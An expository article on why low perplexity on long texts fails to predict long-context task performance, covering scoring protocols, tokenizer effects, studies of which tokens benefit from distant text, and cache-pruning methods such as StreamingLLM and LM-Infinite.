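# Perplexity and task performance in long-context language models: why they diverge and how evaluators have responded

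## Perplexity, long contexts and the tasks models are meant to do

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Perplexity, which dates from the 1970s, summarizes how high those probabilities were for the words that did come next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. From about 2019, researchers also relied on perplexity to judge whether models could handle very long inputs, such as whole books. But people who give a model a whole book usually want a summary, an answer to a question or something similar, and low perplexity on long texts has turned out not to be a reliable sign that a model can do such tasks well.

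The gap between perplexity and task performance is easiest to see in a model with a short context window. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, accepts at most 4,096 tokens at a time (a token is usually a word or part of a word), or about ten pages of a novel. Near the end of a novel, it can predict the next word well because the last ten pages contain the grammar, the scene and the characters' names. But if asked who wrote the letter in the first chapter, it can only guess. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2's perplexity was comparable to that of models with long context windows. It also found that the perplexities of three long-context models did not correspond to their results on most downstream tasks, which are tasks with a checkable result, such as answering a question about a document.

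### Loss and perplexity

For each token in a text, the model has assigned some probability P to that token, given the tokens before it. The loss on the token, also known as its negative log-likelihood, is −ln P, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over n tokens:

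perplexity = exp( (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n )

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, give an equivalent form, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here is the calculation for an invented sentence from late in a novel, with each word as one token:

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
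| letter | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| came | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| from | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Marsden | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The losses add up to 8.52, the average is 1.70, and the perplexity is about 5.5. A model that split its probability evenly among five or six candidates at every step would have about the same perplexity.

Suppose Marsden appears only in the first chapter, and a second model, without access to that chapter, gives the name a probability of 0.004. Its perplexity on the sentence is 13.8, clearly worse than the first model's. But over a passage of 1,000 tokens, this error adds less than 0.005 nats to the average loss and raises perplexity by under half a percent. Predicting most tokens in a book requires only recent text.

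### Context length and how developers extend it

Context length is the number of preceding tokens that a model receives. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from 4K tokens to 128K (131,072, by the usual convention) and in one case to 10 million. Developers often reach these lengths through context extension, which means modifying a model trained on shorter inputs, or training it further, so that it accepts longer ones.

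The main obstacle is the position encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token stands. The most common kind, RoPE, rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by angles that grow with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly, and in a typical setting the slowest takes about 63,000 positions to complete a full turn. Training on sequences of 4,096 tokens therefore leaves out many of the angles used at position 10,000, and the model's predictions there tend to become very inaccurate.

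Position interpolation, one of the simplest remedies, divides every position by the ratio of the new length to the old. For an extension from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, the ratio is 4, so position 16,384 gets the angles that position 4,096 had before, and every position stays within the range the model was trained on. About 1,000 steps of further training are enough to adapt the model. But the method slows all the pairs equally, including the fast ones that help performance. Two later methods, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, leave the fast pairs mostly unchanged and slow the slower ones further.

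All of these methods change what a model accepts. Whether it then makes any use of the additional text is a separate question.

### Why perplexity became the default

Book-length text became a standard test when *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko et al., 2019) introduced PG-19, a collection of 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. The cutoff avoids copyright problems. Articles in WikiText-103, a popular benchmark of the time, averaged 3,600 words, and the best models could already use connections across several thousand words. PG-19 books average 69,000 words, though the test set contains only 100 books.

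Perplexity suited such a collection because the correct next word is already in the book, so nobody has to write questions or grade answers. By contrast, NarrativeQA, a question-answering set that also draws on Gutenberg books, needed a matching Wikipedia summary for each book. Rae and colleagues point out that this limited it to 1,527 books.

Perplexity also works on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may answer a question badly, or continue with more questions, even when it has the relevant information. Researchers still use perplexity for this reason. In the experiments of *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), the models could not produce reliable free-form answers to long question-answering tasks, so the researchers measured perplexity on the reference answers instead of grading the models' own. Researchers also had few alternatives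 in 2023, when context windows passed 100K tokens. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* attributes their use of perplexity to the lack of any comprehensive benchmark at that length.

Researchers had some grounds for trusting perplexity. On short texts, according to Liu and colleagues, lower perplexity goes with better task scores quite consistently. On long texts, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that the vast majority of the earlier papers it reviews found that perplexity falls as context grows, and the fall continued from 32K to 64K tokens. Some researchers took this as a sign that the model understood the whole document better. According to Fang and colleagues, by 2024 many claims to have extended a model's context to 32K, 128K or even millions of tokens rested on low perplexity at that length.

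Falling perplexity is weaker evidence than it seems that a model is using the document better, partly because of how researchers compute perplexity.

### How researchers score a long text

The protocol that needs the least compute cuts a document into chunks as long as the model's context and averages the loss over the whole document. *Shortformer* (2020) calls this nonoverlapping inference. The first token of each chunk has no context, the last has nearly a full chunk, and the average token has about half a chunk. Predictions near the start of a chunk are therefore worse, an effect known as the early token curse. The averaged loss thus measures general prediction over a wide mix of context lengths, most of them well short of the model's advertised maximum.

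A sliding window reduces the problem. The window moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and the evaluator scores only the tokens that are new to each window. With a stride of 1, each token after the first window gets as much context as the model can take. This is slower than scoring separate chunks. In an example from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), a model with a four-word context needs two passes over an eight-word text in chunks and five with a sliding window. *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) reports much lower perplexity with sliding windows than with separate chunks for the same model. Sliding-window perplexity measures prediction from a fixed amount of recent text, so if the window is short, the score doesn't show whether the model can use anything further back.

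The early token curse can also explain why perplexity falls with length. Longer chunks mean fewer chunk beginnings, so the average improves even if no token benefits from text thousands of tokens away. *Train Short, Test Long* introduced ALiBi, a position method that reduces the influence of tokens in proportion to their distance, and found that this effect largely accounted for ALiBi's lower perplexity on longer inputs. The finding does not rule out real gains from distant text in other methods, but it means that a falling whole-document average is weak evidence for them.

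Tail scoring avoids the difficulty by computing perplexity only on the last few hundred tokens of a long input, so every scored token has almost the full context before it. But each document contributes very few tokens, so the result can depend heavily on which documents are chosen.

Some researchers plot the loss by position instead of averaging it. The curve should keep falling as long as the model benefits from more text. It flattens when the model stops benefiting and rises sharply when the position encoding fails. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) compared extension methods this way. Past 4K tokens, YaRN and NTK scaling separated from the other methods, but at the longest positions YaRN fell back to about the level of the original Llama 2 while NTK stayed strong. Extension also appeared to make short-range prediction somewhat worse, which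 a single average would have mixed in with the gains at later positions. Plots by position can also be ambiguous, since the end of a document may be easier or harder to predict than the beginning.

The most direct protocol scores the same token twice, once with the long context and once with only a short stretch of recent text. Fang and colleagues subtract the two log probabilities:

long-short difference = ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

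with K at, for example, 64. If Marsden has a probability of 0.4 with the whole book as input and 0.004 with the last 64 tokens, the difference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For "from" it would be close to zero. Because the token is the same in both cases, its intrinsic difficulty cancels out, and what remains is the benefit that this model got from the earlier text.

### Different tokenizers, different perplexities

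Under any evaluation protocol, perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the loss is averaged per token. The PG-19 test set has 6,966,499 words, and the tokenizer in *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) turns them into 10,699,704 tokens, or 1.5359 per word. A model with this tokenizer and a perplexity of 12 would have a loss of 2.48 nats per token, or 3.82 per word. If a second model predicted the books equally well but its tokenizer produced only 1.2 tokens per word, the same 3.82 nats would be spread over fewer tokens. Its loss would be 3.18 nats per token and its perplexity 24, which would make it look far worse than the first model.

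Rae and colleagues anticipated this and prescribed word-level perplexity for PG-19, which divides the total loss by the number of words in the original text and then takes the exponential. Both models above would score about 45. Bits per byte similarly divides the total loss by the number of bytes. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) converts between the two measures on the principle that a text contains the same amount of information however it is segmented. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes testing software that reports both.

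These corrections fix the arithmetic but do not make the comparison neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary yields fewer tokens per byte and more bits per token, but the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens got the best bits per byte. They then examined 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer. Across four benchmarks of short tasks, the correlation between bits per byte and task score ranged from +0.02 to only −0.30. It therefore seems safest to compare perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer, such as several extensions of one base model.

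The issue is also debated outside long-context research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI's figures cover 13 models on a fixed set of text from its codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Mowshowitz objected that tokenizers differ between model families and that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

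### The tasks, and what a correlation would have to show

The experiments repeatedly use four tests of long-context ability. The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a fact in long filler text and asks the model to repeat it. RULER is a suite of 13 synthetic tasks, most of them harder forms of the needle test. Its developers use it to estimate how much of a claimed context length a model can use. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Liu and colleagues list 64K of the claimed 128K tokens as usable. LongBench contains 21 tasks, mostly question answering and summarization, with average lengths between 5,000 and 15,000 words. HELMET covers seven categories of application at controlled lengths up to 128K tokens.

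If perplexity is to stand in for tests like these, models with lower perplexity should score higher, giving a correlation close to −1. To show that perplexity can pick the better of two models at 32K tokens, a researcher has to find this correlation across models at that length. Finding that one model's perplexity and accuracy worsen together across many input lengths does not establish this. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports a test across models, comparing perplexity on a range of held-out texts with HELMET and RULER scores at 32K.

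The correlation also depends on which models are compared. If half of them have broken down completely at the length tested, almost any measure will separate the two halves, and the correlation will look strong. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rose sharply once an input was too long for a model to handle. Within the workable range, however, perplexity barely reflected a steep decline in the models' ability to retrieve facts from the text, and it ranked the models differently from the retrieval tasks. A useful correlation would have to hold among models that all still work at the length tested.

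Finally, perplexity can improve greatly while a model still performs poorly on the task, as an arithmetic experiment in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows. At 16,384 tokens, four times its original training length, Llama 2 had a perplexity above 100, and position interpolation reduced it to 15.38. The model still got few answers right, although such a drop would usually be taken as a sign that the extension had repaired much of the damage. Its perplexity on the answer digits alone was about 16, worse than the 10 it would have scored by guessing blindly among the ten digits.

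## Which words in a book depend on distant pages

Whether perplexity can show that a model has lost the distant pages of a book depends on how many tokens need those pages and how much worse the model predicts those tokens without them. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) investigated both questions with two models that are long out of date. Later work has overturned its best-known finding, that perplexity barely improves beyond the last 2K tokens of context, but its account of which tokens benefit from earlier text has held up better.

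### A test on 49 old books

The more capable of the two models, the Routing Transformer, has 490 million parameters, accepts 8K tokens and held the record for perplexity on PG-19 at the time. Most of its layers use only nearby tokens. The top two also group tokens by content, so a token can draw on earlier ones in its group, however far back they are. The researchers made the second model, the Local Transformer, by replacing the grouping components with local ones that reach back 256 tokens. Because information passes from layer to layer, this model can still draw on tokens up to about 5K back.

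The text came from the 50 books in PG-19's validation set, except an edition of *The Canterbury Tales* whose notes and verse had run together. Scoring all three million tokens would have taken about 100 hours on one GPU, so the researchers sampled 220,000 tokens in chunks of ten. They scored each chunk repeatedly, with more of the preceding text each time, up to 8K tokens. This is a form of tail scoring in which the scored tokens stay the same at every length.

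The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped falling at about 2K tokens of context, and the Local Transformer's began to flatten at about 1K. The gap between them stayed roughly constant at every context length. Most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from better use of nearby text, although it had looked like a benefit of the model's long-range design.

Some groups of tokens did gain from text more than 2K tokens back. The groups overlap slightly, and the results are for the Routing Transformer:

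| Group of tokens | Share of sample | Effect of text beyond 2K |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent tokens (outside the most common 10% of the vocabulary) | 9% | Perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5K, then rose again |
| Later pieces of a split word, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero" | 2% | Some improvement up to 5K |
| Tokens that last appeared more than 2K tokens back | 10% | Steady improvement up to 8K |
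| Tokens that had not appeared before | 16% | Improvement up to about 5K |

The first row shows why the overall curve looked flat. A fall in perplexity from 1,200 to 1,180 lowers the loss by 0.017 nats per token. Averaged over the whole sample, the reduction is 0.0015 nats, which would lower a perplexity of 35 by about 0.05.

Individual tokens can depend heavily on distant text. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the heading "Chapter V" comes 2,300 tokens after "Chapter IV". Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the later "V" by more than 10.

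Perplexity kept falling as context grew to about 5K tokens for fiction and for continuous narratives, but not for non-fiction or for discontinuous works such as magazines and story collections. The effects of the two properties are hard to separate because 25 of the 49 books were both non-fiction and discontinuous, and another 13 were both fiction and continuous.

### What happened when the researchers scrambled the distant text

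To find out what the Routing Transformer used from the distant text, Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in the oldest part of the input or replaced that part with a passage from another book. As long as the nearest 2K tokens remained intact, neither edit changed overall perplexity much, and shuffling lowered it slightly. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) had found that in older and smaller models, word order stopped mattering after about 50 tokens.

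The damage did hurt predictions of the later pieces of split words and of tokens that had last appeared more than 2K tokens back. Deleting only those earlier appearances also made predictions of the repeated tokens worse. So the model retained some information about which words had occurred, though apparently little about their order. In another test, the researchers pasted an exact copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text. Both models used the copy well if it was within the last 512 tokens, but neither benefited if it was more than 2K tokens back.

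The researchers also gave each model a passage and six possible continuations of 128 tokens, five of them from elsewhere in the same book. The continuation with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's choice. Context beyond 2K tokens did not improve accuracy, which was poor and almost the same for both models even though their perplexities clearly differed. In one passage, from Arthur Conan Doyle's *Beyond the City*, an admiral and a young friend are about to set off for a lawyer's office a mile away. The Routing Transformer assigned a perplexity of 74 to the true continuation, in which the two men race each other there, and 34 to a false one set at a woman's bedside.

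Sun, Thai and Iyyer (2022), in *ChapterBreak*, made the task harder by ending each passage at a chapter break and asking models to pick the correct next opening from six in the same story. On 7,355 examples from fan fiction, the Routing Transformer was right 24% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. GPT-2, which accepts only 1K tokens, also got 24%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained specifically to pick continuations reached 41%, so higher scores were possible. On a second set from PG-19, GPT-2 had higher perplexity on the correct openings than the Routing Transformer (78.2 against 72.3) but was right slightly more often (23% against 22%). The one-point difference means little with only 241 examples, but the Routing Transformer's lower perplexity brought no visible advantage.

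### Newer models keep gaining

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* returned to the question with three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and context windows of at least 100K tokens. It started from the premise that human writers seldom draw on very distant passages, except when they return to something they foreshadowed. If models behaved the same way, very long contexts should improve predictions for only a few tokens. The researchers took six PG-19 books, each longer than 64K tokens, and repeatedly doubled the limit on preceding text from 2K to 64K tokens. At each doubling, they counted how many tokens had lower loss and how many had higher loss.

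| Model | Average loss at 2K | Average loss at 64K | Better / worse, 2K to 4K | Better / worse, 32K to 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2.105 | 2.015 | 52.6% / 43.7% | 39.8% / 35.4% |
| YaRN | 1.944 | 1.859 | 55.0% / 45.0% | 44.5% / 41.8% |
| LongLoRA | 2.084 | 1.976 | 54.6% / 45.3% | 45.3% / 41.0% |

The study labels the averages "perplexity", but its formula omits the exponential, so they are losses. With the exponential applied, Yi's perplexity fell from 8.2 to 7.5. More than 40% of tokens improved in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and context doubling. Some tokens presumably did not change because they were in the first 32K of a book, where the preceding text is the same whether the limit is 32K or 64K.

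Nouns and adjectives gained the most, and function words and punctuation mostly gained the least. Tokens also tended to gain more when the five-token phrase they completed was common in the newly added text, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53, which agrees with the earlier finding about repetition. Unlike in the earlier results, the first piece of a split noun or adjective gained more than the later pieces. One possible reason is that the newer models use distant text to predict which name is coming, whereas the Routing Transformer mainly used it to finish a name that had already begun.

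Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They used four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, each about 131,000 tokens long. At up to four places in each document, they scored the same 32 tokens with longer and longer stretches of preceding text. Every doubling of that text lowered the average loss in both collections, with no plateau. This contradicts both the 2K limit and the idea that non-fiction gains nothing from distant text. Poetry may be an exception. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the loss on poetry seemed to level off, while the loss on web pages and Wikipedia was still falling at about 10,000 characters.

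The gains shrink as the context grows. In the books that Lufkin and colleagues tested, each doubling of the context brought roughly 80% of the gain from the one before. At that rate, going from 32K to 64K brings less than half the gain of going from 2K to 4K, even though it adds 16 times as much text. In the 2024 study, the gain from the last doubling was about 30% of the gain from the first.

The early plateau was probably due more to the models than to the books. Scheibner and colleagues tracked a model's loss as they trained it. Predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. Distant text could therefore seem useless for prediction when the model had simply had too little training.

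The order of distant words also matters more than the 2021 experiments suggested. Lufkin and colleagues cut the preceding text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one, keeping the word order within each chunk. Even with chunks of 2,400 tokens, shuffling made the earlier text somewhat less useful for predicting what followed.

They also tested an explanation from the 2024 study, that growing overconfidence might account for part of the fall in perplexity. The study's researchers had noticed that longer contexts made models more confident even about tokens they got wrong. If confidence had grown faster than accuracy, the models' actual loss would have diverged from the loss implied by their own probabilities. But the two stayed within about 4% of each other on average, from 16 tokens of context to about 100 kilobytes.

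### Many small gains and a few large ones

Only a few tokens depend on distant text, even though 40% improved when the model was given more of it. The 40% includes every improvement, however tiny, and almost as many tokens got worse. Almost any change to a model's input raises some probabilities and lowers others. The percentage of tokens that improved minus the percentage that got worse is more informative, and it ranged from 10 percentage points down to 2.7.

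Suppose that when the context doubles, the loss falls by 0.02 nats on 44 of 100 tokens, rises by 0.02 on 41, stays the same on 14, and falls by 0.84 on one, a name from an early chapter. The average loss falls by 0.009 nats, about what the 2024 study found for the last doubling, and the 45% share of improved tokens is also realistic. The name accounts for more than 90% of the net improvement. The average and percentages could be the same if the loss fell by about 0.04 nats on each of the 45 improved tokens and still rose by about 0.02 on each of the 41 that got worse, so counting improved tokens cannot distinguish one large gain from many small ones.

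Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, come closer to separating small effects from large ones. They took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently, and looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that still produced the right prediction. For government reports with 6K to 7K tokens of context, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% of cases. Under a stricter test, which required the model's whole set of probabilities to stay close to what it was with the full text, 96 tokens were enough in only 36% of cases, so earlier text often shifts the probabilities without changing the model's first choice. The 75% figure probably overstates how often nearby text is enough, because it excludes tokens that the model predicted wrongly or without confidence.

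Scheibner and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of gain in web text. As the context grew, the model predicted a small but growing group of tokens with near certainty, and its uncertainty about the rest fell slightly. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. The study used contexts of at most 4K tokens, so the balance may differ at 64K.

### How an average hides a lost passage

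Suppose 1% of the tokens in a book depend on distant text. Model A has kept the necessary information and gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9. Models B and C have lost it and give each one 0.01. On the other 99% of tokens, A and B have an average loss of 2.0, while C is slightly better at 1.95.

| Model | Probability on the 1% | Loss on the 99% | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
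| A | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.981 | 7.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.026 | 7.58 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.977 | 7.22 |

Model B is 90 times worse than model A at the tokens that need distant text, but its perplexity is less than 5% higher. Model C has the same defect, yet it has lower perplexity than A. On a test of questions about those tokens, A would be right most of the time and C almost never.

If a share f of the tokens needs distant text and a model without that text loses d nats on each, the model can make up for this by lowering its loss on every other token by f × d / (1 − f). Here d is ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, so C needed an improvement of 0.045 nats and had 0.05. If f were 10%, C would need 0.5 nats, and A would have the lower perplexity, at 6.1 against 9.2. In government reports, according to Fang and colleagues, fewer than 10% of tokens gain more than 2 nats from long context. The improvement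 needed is also smaller when d is smaller. If C could still guess the needed tokens with a probability of 0.3, 0.011 nats would be enough.

The example also assumes that the other 99% of tokens gain nothing from distant text, which the newer studies contradict. In the 2024 study, the three models' loss fell by 0.085 to 0.108 nats per token as their context grew from 2K to 64K, about twice the difference between A and B. Perplexity should therefore be fairly good at distinguishing a model that can't use distant text at all from an otherwise identical model that can.

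Differences between models can outweigh even a gain of that size. In the 2024 study, YaRN had a lower loss with 2K tokens of context (1.944) than LongLoRA had with 64K (1.976). If both models split the text into the same tokens, a ranking by perplexity would place YaRN with only the last few pages above LongLoRA with most of a short novel.

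## Models that discard most of the text and keep a low perplexity

Predicting most tokens in a book requires only recent text, so a model can discard nearly all earlier text and still predict the next word well. Some developers build systems that do this to save memory and time. In each layer, a language model stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. This store, called the cache, grows with the text, and each new prediction takes longer because the model has to go through all of it.

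The simplest way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this ruins a model's predictions, but that also keeping the first four tokens restores them.

### Why the first tokens matter

A model draws on earlier text through attention. It compares the current token with each key in the cache, which gives a score x for each earlier token, and turns the scores into weights with a function known as softmax:

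weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The model then uses the weights to average the values. The weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the earlier text is useful. Xiao and colleagues found that models put the surplus weight on the first few tokens of the input, whatever those are, and named these tokens attention sinks. In most layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, more than half of the 4,096th token's attention often went to the first token. This is probably because every later token can attend to the first ones during training, which makes them a convenient place for unneeded weight.

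Suppose the first token receives 60% of the attention weight. When the cache fills and the first token drops out, the other weights grow by a factor of 2.5 so that they add up to 1 again. The model has lost no useful information, but its layers now receive weighted averages unlike those they received in training.

When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens in its cache, its perplexity on the first book in the PG-19 test set was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning. The effect was smaller for Falcon, which had a perplexity of 17.9 without the first tokens and 12.1 with one of them. A cache of only recent tokens can also work if developers train the model with it, as they did with the Local Transformer.

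StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, keeps the four sinks and a window of recent tokens. It also numbers the tokens by their place in the cache instead of the text, so their positions stay within the model's training range. For example, if the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, they get positions 0 to 6.

The researchers then joined the PG-19 test books into one sequence and ran models from four families on more than 4 million tokens of it. Perplexity stayed stable except for fluctuations at the boundaries between books. The Llama 2 models had a cache of 2,048 tokens, about 0.05% of 4 million.

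The size of the cache made little difference. On 400,000 tokens from the same books, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.73 with a cache of 512 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. Another model, MPT, did slightly worse with every increase. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the models might not be making full use of the text they had.

### Questions about text that has left the cache

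To test StreamingLLM on questions, Xiao and colleagues fed models a long stream of short lines and asked a question after every ten. In the main version of the test, the answer was always 20 lines back, well within the cache, and accuracy held up reasonably well as the input approached 120,000 tokens. In a second version, they moved the answer further back. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with a 32K context window, averaged over 100 samples of 100 questions each:

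| Tokens between answer and question | 2,048-token cache | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 | 75.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 | 0% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 | 0% | 0% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| 9,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.7% |
| 18,400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell to zero as soon as the answer was out of the cache. The model computed the keys and values of the recent tokens while older text was still available, so they could in principle have carried some of it forward, but evidently they carried nothing that helped with these questions. A larger cache moved the cutoff back, but the model did not always use what the cache held. When the answer was 9,200 tokens back, the largest cache still contained it, but the model was right less than half the time.

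Xiao and colleagues write that StreamingLLM "does not extend the models' context window" or improve long-term memory, and that it does not suit question answering or summarization of long documents. They recommend it for uses such as everyday conversation, where recent text is enough. They tested this kind of use by giving the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model science questions in one continuous stream. With StreamingLLM, the model got 71.3% of the easier set right, the same as when it received the questions one at a time. With a plain window, it got 3.6%.

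For long documents, the choice of tokens to keep made a large difference. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, the chat model scored 18.7 when it received the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens of each input. StreamingLLM, also limited to 3,500 tokens, scored 11.6 with four sinks and the last 3,496 tokens, and 18.2 with 1,750 tokens from each end. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the four-sink setting lost important information at the start of the input.

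### A sequence of 200 million tokens

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, independently arrived at almost the same method. Each token attends to the first few tokens and to the most recent ones, up to the length the model was trained on. The method also caps distance at that length, so the model never treats the first tokens as further away. They explain the importance of the first tokens somewhat differently. After the second layer of Llama 2, the vectors for these tokens lie in a separate region that an average over later tokens cannot reach.

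Leaving out either part of the method made the original LLaMA's loss grow rapidly on 8K-token inputs. With both parts, Llama 2's loss stayed low and roughly stable over a sequence of 200 million tokens.

Han and colleagues made this 200-million-token sequence by drawing research papers at random from a collection and joining them end to end. If each paper had about 20,000 tokens, the sequence would contain 10,000 papers. The earlier papers have no particular connection to the current one, so even a model with perfect memory would gain little from them. A model that keeps only recent text can reach nearly the same perplexity, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two models.

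The researchers sampled papers with replacement, so the same paper could appear more than once. A model that still had access to the first copy could predict the second almost perfectly, and its loss would drop. If many papers did recur, a flat loss curve would be evidence that the model was not using distant text. The test does show that the model keeps working after 200 million tokens, whereas the unmodified Llama 2 stopped producing valid probabilities soon after 10,000.

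LM-Infinite also did well at retrieval, but with an addition that the perplexity runs did not need. In the layers above the fifth, each attention head could also use the five tokens from the middle of the text that matched best. The model thus regained access to text that the basic method ignores. The test hid a passkey at a random place in distracting text and asked for it at the end:

| Input length | Llama 2 chat, last 4K tokens only | With LM-Infinite and middle tokens |
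|---|---|---|
| 6K | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| 8K | 55.3% | 90.8% |
| 10K | 38.8% | 86.5% |
| 12K | 32.8% | 79.3% |
| 16K | 27.3% | 79.1% |

The truncated model found the passkey 27% of the time, close to the share of the text it received, which was 4,000 of 16,000 tokens. The middle tokens seem to account for most of LM-Infinite's advantage. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 94% to 46% when Han and colleagues made these tokens available only above the eighth layer instead of the fifth. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, LM-Infinite scored 31.3 against 30.1 for truncation, a much smaller lead that also depended on the middle tokens.

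The method described in this work keeps perplexity low without any text from the middle of the input, but a version of it needs that text to answer questions.

### ALiBi's gradual window

ALiBi keeps all the text but penalizes distant tokens, which has a similar effect to discarding them. Before the softmax, it subtracts m × distance from each attention score, where m is a fixed slope that differs between heads. A model with eight heads has slopes of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A penalty of 10 divides a token's weight by about 22,000 relative to an unpenalized token. The head with the steepest slope applies that penalty 20 tokens back, and the head with the gentlest slope applies it 2,560 tokens back. A distant token can still affect the output if its key matches the query extremely well, but most contribute almost nothing. Adding more distant text therefore changes the predictions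 very little, and perplexity stays flat.

*Train Short, Test Long* tested this by giving every scored token the longest context available. A model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 on inputs of that length and 18.30 on inputs of 3,072 tokens. A model trained on 3,072 tokens scored 16.96 at that length, so the additional text probably contained useful information that the first model missed. The researchers concluded that ALiBi might not be using any context beyond its training length. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* gives the same explanation for ALiBi's stable perplexity on long inputs.

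*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) made the comparison with a window explicit. It varied ALiBi's slopes and also tried windows of fixed size, measuring perplexity on research papers at three input lengths:

| Type of attention | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi with its usual slopes | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.94 |
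| Slope of 1 in every head | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| Slope of 1/256 in every head | 5.70 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| Window of 40 tokens | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Window of 320 tokens | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

The model with the narrowest attention window, 40 tokens in each layer, has the flattest perplexity curve. The settings that let every head attend to more distant tokens had much lower perplexity at 512 tokens, but their perplexity rose sharply at longer lengths. Perplexity can therefore stay perfectly flat because a model doesn't use distant text.

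### When perplexity keeps falling

A perplexity that stays flat as the input grows shows that the model's predictions do not get worse. A falling perplexity is evidence that the additional text improves those predictions, provided the evaluator has ruled out the early token curse. But the improvement may come from the topic, the style or the names of the characters, so it does not show that the model can recover a given fact.

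The clearest example is the model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). It has a sliding attention window of 8K tokens, but it keeps learning from the text as it processes it. After every 1K tokens, it updates some of its weights to reduce its loss on those tokens, as in ordinary training. Text that has left the window can still influence predictions through the changed weights. The updates change only non-attention layers in the last quarter of the network, and the researchers trained the starting weights to give a low loss after such updates. At 128K tokens, the model processes its input 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, which keeps every token in its cache.

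Tandon and colleagues compared the test-time training model with full attention and five other designs, all with 3 billion parameters and the same amount of training. They trained a separate version of each design for each of five context lengths, from 8K to 128K, and measured the loss on held-out books. The loss of full attention fell with every increase in length, and the loss of the test-time training model was lower by the same amount at every length. But the loss of the plain sliding-window model rose beyond 32K. The researchers attribute this rise to noisier training at long lengths, which outweighed the model's small gain from the additional text.

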